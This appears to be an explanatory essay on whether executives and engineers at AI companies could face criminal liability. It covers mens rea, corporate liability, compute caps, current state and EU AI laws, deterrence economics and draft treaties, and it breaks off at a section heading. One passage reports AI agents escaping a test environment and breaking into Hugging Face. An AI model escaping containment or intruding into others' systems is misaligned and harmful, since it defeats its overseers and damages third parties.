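# Personal criminal liability for executives and engineers who break AI rules

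## What personal criminal liability means and where AI law stands

Personal criminal liability means that an individual can be prosecuted for something they did or failed to do and, if convicted, face a fine, a prison term or a criminal record. Lawyers also call it individual liability, to distinguish it from entity liability, which falls on the company itself and which the company usually settles by paying a fine. Both can arise from the same events. When a bank launders money, prosecutors may charge the bank, the manager who approved the accounts, both or neither.

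Legislators writing rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have so far relied almost entirely on entity liability, which penalizes the company rather than the individuals who work there. Those companies' executives and employees can already go to prison under older laws for violating export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips abroad, or for stealing trade secrets. Governments could extend the threat of prison to rules about AI itself, including limits on how large a model anyone may train. The case for doing so assumes that fear of prosecution would deter an executive or engineer from breaking a rule that a company facing only a fine would break.

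### The act and the state of mind

Most crimes have two elements: an act (*actus reus*), which can be a failure to do something the law requires, and the defendant's state of mind at the time (*mens rea*). A prosecutor normally has to prove both against the same person. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability and generative AI, explains these elements from first principles.

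Criminal law commonly grades mens rea in four levels, from the most blameworthy to the least. Suppose that a factory stands beside a river:

- **Intent.** The manager pours solvent into the water because she wants to kill the fish in a rival's hatchery downstream.
- **Knowledge.** She pours it to save on disposal costs. She has nothing against the fish, but she is practically certain that they will die.
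- **Recklessness.** An inspector has warned her that a storage tank may be leaking, and she goes on using it.
- **Negligence.** She never has the tank inspected and has no idea that it leaks, though any careful manager would have found out.

Under most ordinary US criminal statutes, knowledge means knowledge of the facts, so a defendant who knew what she was doing is guilty even if she did not know it was illegal. Export-control law may also require proof that she acted "wilfully", knowing that her conduct was unlawful. An engineer who ships chips abroad, knowing where they are going but honestly believing that no licence is needed, has acted knowingly but perhaps not wilfully. If a defendant believes that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it, US courts call this wilful blindness and treat it as knowledge.

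A few offences dispense with mens rea altogether, and lawyers call this strict liability. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory and public-welfare offences with modest penalties. (A neighbouring rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, lets US courts convict an officer who had the power to prevent certain violations, even one who neither took part nor knew.)

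When a product injures someone and nobody intended harm, the argument tends to be about recklessness. Just Security compares three cases. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three passengers. They argued that Ford's executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted. The defendant was the company, though the prosecutors' theory depended on what particular executives knew. In Tempe, Arizona, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. The third case, which did not involve technology, was that of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large dogs with a record of about thirty alarming incidents, ignored repeated advice to muzzle them, and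 saw them kill a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. California's Supreme Court, reviewing the murder charge, held that it required awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life, but not an intent to harm.

The guide's inference is that liability follows when the defendant received specific warnings and disregarded them. That seems right but incomplete, because Knoller walked the dogs herself. In an AI company, many people may be involved between the warning and the harm, and the person who was warned may not be the one who made the decision.

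### Convicting a company and convicting a person

A company has no mind, so the law treats the intent of its staff as the company's own. In the United States, under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty of crimes its employees commit within the scope of their employment and for its benefit. English law is narrower, though Parliament has recently widened it. As Slabe describes the English test, the person who acted must have been a senior manager acting within the scope of his or her authority. If a junior engineer falsifies a safety report to help her employer meet a deadline, the company can be guilty under American law, but under the English test prosecutors would have to find a senior manager who committed the offence.

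Both rules attribute an employee's guilt to the firm, but neither attributes the firm's guilt to individuals, so a company's conviction proves nothing against its chief executive. To convict the chief executive, a prosecutor must show what that person did, or culpably failed to do, and in what state of mind. A company can therefore plead guilty because of conduct by people who are never charged. The sanctions also differ, since courts cannot imprison a company. Slabe argues that a corporate conviction still affects the people behind the company, through shareholders' capital and officers' careers, but this is a claim about incentives that needs separate evidence.

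It is harder to attribute a guilty mind to a company when an AI system causes the harm. In July 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A human who did the same would have committed several offences. But an AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager and has no guilty mind to attribute to the company, so in Slabe's view no existing crime squarely fits. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating a firm's AI as if it were an employee. Slabe would instead create a new corporate offence. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Either change would make companies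 easier to convict but would do little to expose the individuals inside them to criminal liability.

### Compute caps and the ways to break one

A rule that limits something measurable would raise fewer of these difficulties. The usual candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one basic arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. A compute cap is a legal limit on how many FLOPs a developer may use to train a model.

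Several statutes already use operation counts, though for a different purpose. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Crossing that threshold is lawful but brings duties. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, while 100,000 such chips at full speed would need less than twelve days. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training by reward) and other material changes. If one team trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second team adds 2 × 10^25 in later training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the second team takes the model over the threshold with less than a fifth of the operations.

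No international compute cap is in force. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September 2026, treats a US-China agreement as still to be negotiated. Treaties bind states, so a government that joined one would generally have to write offences into its own law before its prosecutors could charge anyone. Four kinds of breach are most likely to become offences.

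The most obvious offence is training above the cap. A prosecutor would need to show that the run exceeded the limit and that the defendant had the required state of mind about the amount of computation, but not that anyone foresaw harm. A second offence is making a false declaration, such as understating the size of a training run or leaving a data centre out of a return to the inspectors. This resembles ordinary fraud, and a signature at least identifies a person to question. An agreement might also ban certain research, for instance on methods that extract more capability from the same computation, since these would weaken the cap. The two sides would then argue over whether a given experiment fell within the ban and whether the researcher knew that it did. Lastly, a company or trader might move AI chips without declaring the transfer, which comes closest to the export-control offences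 that prosecutors already charge.

### What AI statutes provide in late 2026

Current laws are much milder than any of this, and the largest fines are in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the July 2026 consolidation of the EU's AI Act, under which the Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks) up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to supply information, supplied misleading information, ignored a measure the Commission had requested, or refused access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate.

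Although these are mens rea terms, the fine involves no criminal conviction and falls on the provider. The Act's definition of "provider", quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, includes natural persons only if they develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name, so an employee of a large developer is not a provider.

Three American states have passed laws on a common template. California acted first, passing SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. It also bars them from making materially false statements about any of this. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which a court can order without a criminal conviction. Only the state's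 Attorney General may seek it. The penalty clause requires no particular state of mind for a missing document or an unreported incident. False statements are exempt if the speaker acted reasonably and in good faith.

Amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer will pay at most $1 million for its first violation, down from $10 million, and at most $3 million for each later one, down from $30 million. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois adopted the same reduced maximums in SB 315. It is also the only one of the three states to require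 annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference.

In all three states the main penalties fall on the large frontier developer, but New York's and Illinois's disclosure rules might also reach individuals. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement giving its owners, addresses and contacts. If "any person" develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current statement on file, or submits false information in one, the regulator may levy $1,000 a day. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define "person" in a way that can include an individual, so a literal reading could apply the penalty to an engineer who operates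 the model. That reading is strained, because the duty to file belongs to the developer and New York's clause counts the days on which "the entity" fails to file (Illinois's says "the person"). Even if a court accepted it, the penalty would be civil, and a full year of default would cost $365,000.

Illinois's audit rules come closer to personal responsibility but attach no sanction to it. The auditor must assess whether the company has designated senior people to carry out its safety commitments and given them the power to do so. Other regulated industries commonly use designated persons, who are named in advance as answerable for a specified duty. In Illinois, any penalty for breaking the commitments falls on the company.

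Outside these four regimes, Italy's Law 132 of 2025 delegated to the government the power to create offences concerning the security of AI systems, but nobody can be prosecuted for such an offence until a decree defines it. Chinese regulators can fine "directly responsible" staff as well as the company under the cybersecurity and data laws that apply to AI services, but these fines are administrative and carry no criminal record. In New York, a licensing bill, A. 3356, published online by the New York State Senate, would allow civil or criminal penalties against any person, including individuals, but it is not law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported that US federal AI-specific legislation was still moving slowly in August 2026.

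General criminal law still applies, and Florida is testing its use against an AI company. Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* describes how the state's Attorney General has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and separately sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Under the criminal theory outlined by the law firm Jones Walker, Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, who is as guilty as the person who commits it. Based on the subpoena, the firm expects investigators to look for evidence that the company knew of a risk, made design choices despite it, and made public statements that contradicted what it knew.

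Awareness may not be enough to convict someone of aiding a crime, which typically requires a purpose to see the crime succeed. Just Security contrasts two federal prosecutions to show the difference. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached the advertisers. Two of the company's officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three more. FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. A chatbot that answers lawful and unlawful users on the same terms looks more like FedEx. To convict anyone at OpenAI of aiding a crime, Florida would probably need records showing that a particular person there meant to help.

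## Why a fine on the company may not deter the people who run it

In the standard economic account, which goes back to a 1968 article by Gary Becker, a fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught and convicted exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. In *No Soul to Damn*, the law professor John Coffee (1981) gave the example of an offence that would bring in $1 million and carry a 25% risk of conviction. A $1 million fine would cost the company $250,000 on average, so the offence would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed $4 million to make it unprofitable. Executives may not calculate this way in practice, which is a question for empirical studies.

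### The deterrence trap

A company cannot pay more than it has. Coffee imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million by breaking the law, with an 8% risk of conviction. To offset the gain, the fine would have to be $12.5 million, more than the company has, and raising it to $50 million would add nothing to the threat. Coffee called this the "deterrence trap". Courts can imprison a person who cannot pay a large enough fine, but they cannot imprison a company.

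No fine the company can pay will deter an offence if the probability of conviction is lower than the gain as a share of the company's wealth (10% in Coffee's example). Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how often offences are discovered. Price-fixing is hard to hide because rival firms have to conspire, many employees know about it and the prices leave a pattern. Coffee thought that safety and environmental offences were easier to conceal, since they can stay inside one firm and the people they injure may never find out. An undeclared training run is probably more like a safety or environmental offence than like price-fixing.

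Courts may also refuse to impose a fine that the company could afford. Shareholders and creditors bear part of a large fine, and the company may pass the rest on through layoffs or higher prices. Coffee argued that judges hold back because they foresee this "overspill". After the American electrical equipment industry's price-fixing conspiracy of the 1950s, the average corporate offender paid $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, less than 0.3% of its net profit for the year.

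### An illustration using OpenAI's reported finances

A rough calculation can illustrate how a percentage fine might compare with the gain from breaking a compute cap. It does not imply that OpenAI intends a breach. Suppose that the maximum fine were 3% of annual turnover, as the EU's AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose AI models, that exceeding the cap would add 2% to the company's value, and that the authorities had a 30% chance of detecting and proving the breach.

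The financial figures come from press reports that rely on unnamed sources. In an Axios report of 29 September, *Scoop*, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Bloomberg's Torrence, Ludlow and Ghaffary reported that the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion (*OpenAI eyes raising $30 billion in funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*). Later reports gave lower figures for both. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that OpenAI's own revenue figure was $50 billion. The $70 billion figure had been adjusted upward for comparison with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners differently. In November, Talk Fuse relayed a Bloomberg report that put the valuation at $1.25 trillion (*OpenAI secures $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

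| | September reports | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue run rate | $70 billion | $50 billion |
| Maximum fine (3%) | $2.1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Valuation | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Assumed gain from the breach (2%) | $28 billion | $25 billion |
| Expected fine (30% chance) | $0.63 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Fine needed to deter | about $93 billion | about $83 billion |

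On the September figures, the gain is about 44 times the expected fine. Better detection alone would not make the fine exceed the gain, since even a company certain of conviction would gain $28 billion and pay $2.1 billion. The real maximum fine would probably be lower still. CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* notes that a run rate is often one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it overstates a year's turnover when a company is growing quickly.

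The assumed gain of $28 billion is the least certain number, because nobody knows what a breach would be worth. A regulator might also be able to take the gain away by ordering the company to delete the model. The company would then keep the $28 billion only if it escaped conviction, so its expected gain would be $19.6 billion. The fine needed to deter the breach would be about $65 billion, still some thirty times the maximum. Without a deletion order, the 3% fine would deter only breaches worth less than $630 million, or about 0.05% of the company's value.

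The obstacle here, though, is the 3% limit rather than Coffee's trap, because a fine of $93 billion is less than 7% of the value of a $1.4 trillion company. The fine needed would exceed the company's value only if the chance of conviction fell below 2%. Coffee also proposed a way to collect very large sums without draining a company's cash. Under his "equity fine", the convicted company would issue new shares to a public fund for crime victims, which could then sell them. In this example, the fund would receive about 6.7% of OpenAI. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and the company would have less reason to lay off workers.

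Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), writing about environmental offences, treat prison as a possible second-best option when an individual's assets or a statutory limit keep fines too low. But a legislature can raise a statutory limit, so anyone who favours prison on this ground has to explain why lawmakers shouldn't try a much larger fine first. The better reason for prison is that the people who decide to break the rule don't pay the company's fine.

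### What the manager stands to lose

Shareholders pay a corporate fine through a fall in the value of their shares. The manager who caused it keeps her salary, bonus and position unless someone takes them away, so she may have good reason to commit an offence that is bad for the company. Coffee describes a crime with a 40% risk of detection, which is presumably too high to attract the company. But if the manager has a 50% chance of losing her job for missing a profit target when she obeys the law, the crime may be the safer choice for her.

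Coffee believed that most corporate crime began in lower and middle management, where head office set targets and asked few questions about how people met them. A breach of a compute cap may not fit this pattern, because a training run on that scale would cost so much that senior executives would almost certainly have to approve it. Pressure to meet targets fits a false declaration better, for example by a team leader who discovers that her run has gone over the limit and reports a smaller number.

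Executives often own shares, so they bear part of the fine, but they also receive part of the gain. In the illustration, an executive with 0.1% of the company would gain $28 million from the breach and lose $630,000 in expected fines. Her shares therefore give her the same incentive to break the rule as the company has.

The threat of prosecution adds a penalty that falls on an executive personally. Whether it deters her depends on what her employer might do if she refuses to break the law. Coffee imagines a division manager who can secure a foreign arms sale only by bribing an official. If he pays the bribe, he has a 25% chance of being convicted. If he doesn't, he has a 75% chance of losing his job. Because he considers a conviction three times as bad as dismissal, the two threats balance exactly. Coffee concluded that the law should target both the company and the individual, because if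 it punished only individuals, senior managers could go on demanding results and sacrifice any subordinate whom prosecutors caught.

### When prison can add to a company's liability

Even a company that pays for all the harm it causes may be unable to make its staff careful enough. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) shows why with a numerical example in which an employee can reduce the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care. Her care costs her the equivalent of $2,000 and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking.

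The harshest penalty the company can impose on an employee is to withhold her wages after an accident. It must offer a wage of about $32,323 to leave a careful employee with the $30,000 she needs to take the job. But a careless employee would collect that wage 96% of the time, so she would average $31,030 and avoid the cost of taking care. Even with this penalty, she is better off being careless.

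Suppose the state can also fine her $100,000, out of assets that her employer cannot reach. The company now has to offer a wage of $33,333 to compensate her for the risk. She still nets $30,000 if she is careful but can expect only $28,000 if she is careless, so she takes care. The company also benefits, because its expected cost per employee, including accidents, falls from $50,000 to $38,000 despite the higher wage.

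Prison becomes relevant when even the largest fine an employee could pay would be too small to deter them. Polinsky and Shavell find that some prison time is then worthwhile if the burden on society is small enough. If that burden includes the prisoner's own suffering, the best sentence may be zero. They find a stronger case for prison when employees face it only for falling below a set standard of care. Careful employees can then avoid punishment, so the threat can work without the state imprisoning many people. Wrongful convictions weaken this argument because they could make employees too cautious or drive them away from useful work.

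Polinsky and Shavell assumed that few executives, except perhaps in very large corporations, were worth several million dollars. Some AI executives are far richer, so a personal fine could take much more from them, though possibly still much less than the harm a dangerous model might cause. A more serious difference is that the company in Polinsky and Shavell's example wants its employees to take care, whereas in the OpenAI illustration the fine is so low that the company would profit from the breach. The state could not count on such a company to discipline anyone, and the threat of prison would have to overcome the company's encouragement.

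### Who pays when an executive is fined

A company can cancel much of a personal fine's effect through indemnification, which means paying an employee's legal costs, settlements or fines. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where section 145 of the General Corporation Law limits this. In a criminal case, the company may cover a director's, officer's or employee's legal costs and fines if that person acted in good faith, reasonably believed that the conduct served or at least did not oppose the company's interests, and had no reasonable cause to think it unlawful. A conviction does not by itself prove that the person failed this test. The company might therefore pay the fine of an officer convicted of an offence that requires no guilty knowledge, but it almost certainly could not do so for an officer who knowingly exceeded a compute cap.

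Delaware companies may also pay a current director's or officer's legal fees while a case is under way, if that person promises to repay any money they turn out not to be entitled to. If a director or officer wins, the company must cover the cost of the defence.

Companies usually buy directors' and officers' insurance as well. Delaware lets them insure people even against liabilities the company could not indemnify. The policies commonly exclude criminal fines. They also commonly exclude deliberate crimes, but often only after a final judgment, so the insurer may fund the defence until then.

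Polinsky and Shavell would let employees be insured or indemnified, provided that the employee's liability and the company's together equal the harm. The company would then still have a reason to prevent the offence. If a statute caps the corporate fine far below the harm, that condition fails, and indemnification only weakens personal fines.

A company cannot serve a prison sentence for an employee. It can support the employee's family, hold the job open or pay a large sum on release, and it might be able to pay someone enough to accept the risk of prison.

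### The case for fining only the company

Chicago School economists, notably Richard Posner, argued that the state should fine the company heavily enough to deter offences and let it discipline its own staff. The company already supervises them and can dismiss someone on suspicion, without proving a case beyond reasonable doubt. This argument is good for junior employees, provided that the company has a strong reason to prevent the offence, but weaker for senior executives. Coffee found little sign that large companies disciplined them, and a chief executive who approved an illegal training run would be unlikely to investigate it. Dismissal is also a mild threat to someone whom a rival would hire. A harsher corporate penalty does not always help, since Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of ruin can discourage monitoring within professional firms, such as accountancy partnerships.

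Another objection is that if managers demand higher salaries for risking prison, the threat of prison becomes an indirect and expensive fine on the company. A survey of the economic literature on FindLaw reports a similar result for ordinary civil liability. It found that whether the employer or the employee is liable makes little difference when both can pay and can easily bargain with each other.

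The law professors Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman point out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that a company will not compensate employees for risking prosecution over deliberate offences that it does not profit from. This argument applies only if the corporate fine is high enough to remove the profit. In the OpenAI illustration, the company's expected profit after the fine is more than $27 billion, so it could pay twenty people $100 million each to take part and still keep over $25 billion.

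Paying people to risk prison would be harder than the arithmetic alone makes it look. No court would enforce a contract to commit a crime, the payments would be evidence, and each person approached could become a witness. Some people would refuse at any price. The threat of prison is therefore likely to work better when a breach needs many employees to cooperate than when a few loyal executives can manage it alone.

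The strongest argument for corporate liability is that the company holds the evidence. It has the logs and internal messages, and it can find out who approved what. Coffee (2022) argues that executives can be deterred but that senior ones are hard to identify and prosecute. In Coffee's view, the law therefore needs corporate liability to make companies report offences and turn in those responsible. This is a good reason to keep fining companies, but it assumes that prosecutors will charge the people the companies identify.

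Arlen and Kraakman likewise think that individual liability often needs to be combined with corporate liability. Employees may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and the state may find it costly to catch them. Prison solves only part of this problem, because it is expensive and the state has to reserve the longest sentences for the worst crimes. Yet an ordinary corporate fine can discourage a company from investigating its own staff, because an investigation makes it more likely that the government will discover the offence and fine the company.

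They propose a high penalty with a reduction for companies that monitor their staff, investigate and report. A company that did all of this would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an offence caused $30 million of harm and had a 30% chance of detection, the company would owe $100 million after the reduction and more without it. The remaining fine would keep the offence from being profitable, while the reduction would give the company a reason to identify the people responsible. A low statutory maximum leaves little room for such a reduction. In the OpenAI illustration, handing over the executives who approved the breach could save the company at most $2.1 billion in fines, but the company might lose a model worth $28 billion as a result.

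## Proposals to make AI lab leaders personally answerable

Several writers and legislators have proposed rules under which the leaders or staff of AI companies could face criminal charges. A prosecutor would need a law that specifies who can be guilty, the prohibited act, the required mens rea and the maximum penalty. Few of the proposals settle more than one or two of these points. The writers and legislators were mostly trying to work out how to stop dangerous AI development, and they seem to have left the criminal law for later.

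### Two draft treaties

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOPs to develop. States would also have to regulate systems above 10^21 FLOPs, for example by requiring outside audits. The draft places these duties on states, which would promise to prohibit systems above the cap and to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty. Each government could do so by imprisoning executives, fining companies or cutting off the power to a data centre.

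A government would have to be careful about copying the draft's wording into its criminal law. The ban extends to the "possession and use" of systems above the cap, which many existing models exceed. Read literally, an offence in those words would make it a crime to use a leading chatbot.

A longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits AI training. Developers could train freely up to 10^22 FLOPs. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the state would have to report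 the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it in writing. States would have to ban any run above 10^24. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed that level by mid-2025, but nobody could train them further by more than 10^23 FLOPs.

These limits are low. The cap is a hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOPs in roughly a week and 10^24 in about two years. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Professors and start-up founders could therefore break the reporting rule, as well as the heads of frontier developers.

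### Penalties for forbidden research

Article IV of the MIRI draft requires each state to ban training above the cap but lets the state choose the penalty. Article VIII restricts research that would bring general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence or sharply cut the computation needed to build it. It also restricts research into better AI chips and ways to train AI outside monitored facilities. Article IX requires each state to deter such research by imposing penalties on "domestic researchers and organizations", changing its laws if necessary. The article does not specify a mens rea requirement or a sentence. Since it does not require the penalties to be criminal, a state could arguably comply with civil fines alone.

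The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter it, and these requirements may conflict. Large training runs are hard to hide, but an experiment on a more efficient algorithm might need only a few chips. If the authorities discovered one such experiment in fifty, a five-year sentence would average about five weeks in prison per experiment. A sentence long enough to deter might then look excessive for anything the researcher had done. Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe and cite the Atomic Energy Act, under which Americans can go to prison for disclosing nuclear secrets.

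The offence would also be hard to define. The coalition's technical body could redraw the boundary of prohibited research, and the draft tells states not to assist such research by funding, teaching or publishing it. A state that applied the same list to its citizens might prosecute a lecturer for explaining a training method that was banned after she wrote her notes. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also raise free speech questions. Scher and colleagues mention the 1979 case in which the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy rules were constitutional.

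The draft would at least give researchers some warning. Each state's agency would have to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and tell them what the agreement restricts, and the technical body would answer questions about borderline cases. This would also help prosecutors, because a researcher who had received a written ruling could hardly claim ignorance.

At first, the number of people to warn might be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues do not rely on punishment alone, because they think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They cite a programme that gave former Soviet nuclear scientists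 peaceful work. They would also let governments monitor researchers' employment. Another version of Article IX, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, would let governments monitor researchers' whereabouts as well.

In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might extend crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, limits these crimes to acts such as murder and enslavement that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Training a model is not such an attack, so states would have to amend the definition. It is also unclear whether the court could try an American or Chinese researcher. Even under an amended definition, the suggested intent requirement would excuse almost everyone likely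 to build superintelligence, because a researcher who expects it to cure diseases, and is wrong about the danger, has not deliberately acted at humanity's expense.

### How a treaty duty becomes a crime

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. If they are right, some governments may already be in breach. Because the duty falls on states, no executive is in breach of it, and a prosecutor could not charge anyone on that basis alone.

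The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how a duty on states can reach individuals. Under Article VII, each state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything that the convention forbids states to do. It must pass "penal legislation" (criminal law) for this purpose, so civil fines alone are not enough, and it must apply that legislation to its citizens abroad. Negotiators of an AI agreement who wanted executives to face prison in every member state would need wording closer to Article VII than to MIRI's Article IX.

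The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed a law to implement it in October 1998. The convention specified neither the mental state required for guilt nor the sentence, so Congress had to set both. Under section 229 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly develops, acquires, possesses or uses a chemical weapon commits a crime, as does anyone who helps. A judge can impose a prison sentence of any length, and if someone dies, the penalty can be life imprisonment or death.

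American courts then had to decide how far the new crime reached. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another chemical online and tried at least 24 times to poison her friend by spreading the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229. She pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

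The statute's text seemed to cover Bond, since it defined a chemical weapon as almost any chemical that can harm people or animals, unless the owner intends a peaceful use. But the Supreme Court threw out her conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Six justices declined to read a law against chemical warfare as covering a local assault that Pennsylvania could prosecute itself, because Congress had not clearly indicated that it should. The other three thought that the law covered Bond but that Congress had no power to pass it.

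*Bond* would probably be of little help to an executive who approved a training run above a compute cap. The treaty would exist to prevent runs of that scale, and no traditional state crime covers them. Congress could also rely on its power to regulate interstate commerce, an argument the government gave up in Bond's case.

A broad research offence would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. If a statute simply banned research that advances superintelligence, a court might refuse to apply it to a doctoral student who had made a small model train slightly faster. American judges also tend to resolve serious ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they can strike down a statute too vague for people to know what it forbids.

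Another problem is that the cap could change quickly. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold in an emergency for up to thirty days without the approval of the coalition's governing council. A training run that was lawful when it started on Monday might exceed the new limit by Friday. Congress would have to decide whether the criminal limit changed at once or only after an American agency had published the new figure. Waiting for publication would be fairer to engineers and make it easier to prove that they knew the limit.

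### Plans for national regulation

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gives the clearest account of who should be personally liable. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes capping training compute at 10^27 FLOPs and making developers strictly liable for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Victims could then claim compensation without proving fault. A company could avoid strict liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three properties or was safe and controllable. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the most egregious cases. Aguirre doubts that company liability alone would be enough, because he expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines that are "inconsequential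 to these companies".

Aguirre proposes criminal penalties as part of his liability scheme, not his cap, so it is unclear whether an executive who knowingly exceeded the cap without causing harm would be prosecuted. Liability for harm would also come too late for the disaster he fears most, an uncontrollable superintelligence, because no courts might remain to convict anyone. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks. He wants judges to be able to halt dangerous projects in advance and regulators to take over in the long run.

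*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan that Gladstone AI produced for the US State Department, recommended a new agency to license frontier AI and a "criminal and civil liability regime". The regime could assign blame for AI accidents and weaponization at every level of the supply chain, which might include chip suppliers and cloud companies. The executive summary does not specify any offence, defendant or sentence, but *Time* reported that the full plan raised the possibility of jail for publishing the weights of powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained model). That offence would be comparatively easy to trace to a person, because somebody has to upload the files.

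*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, proposes a licensing system. Developers would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOPs, and data centres would need one to operate above 10^17 FLOPs a second. People building applications on a licensed model would need a separate licence. The plan contains no criminal penalties, but legislators could easily add them, because training without a licence is a simple offence to define.

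ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities would be much harder to turn into crimes. The list includes AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that escapes its designated environment. An engineer can estimate the size of a training run before she starts it, but she may discover what the model can do only after she has trained it, so she could build a forbidden system without knowing it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they settled for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do.

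### Bills that threaten individuals

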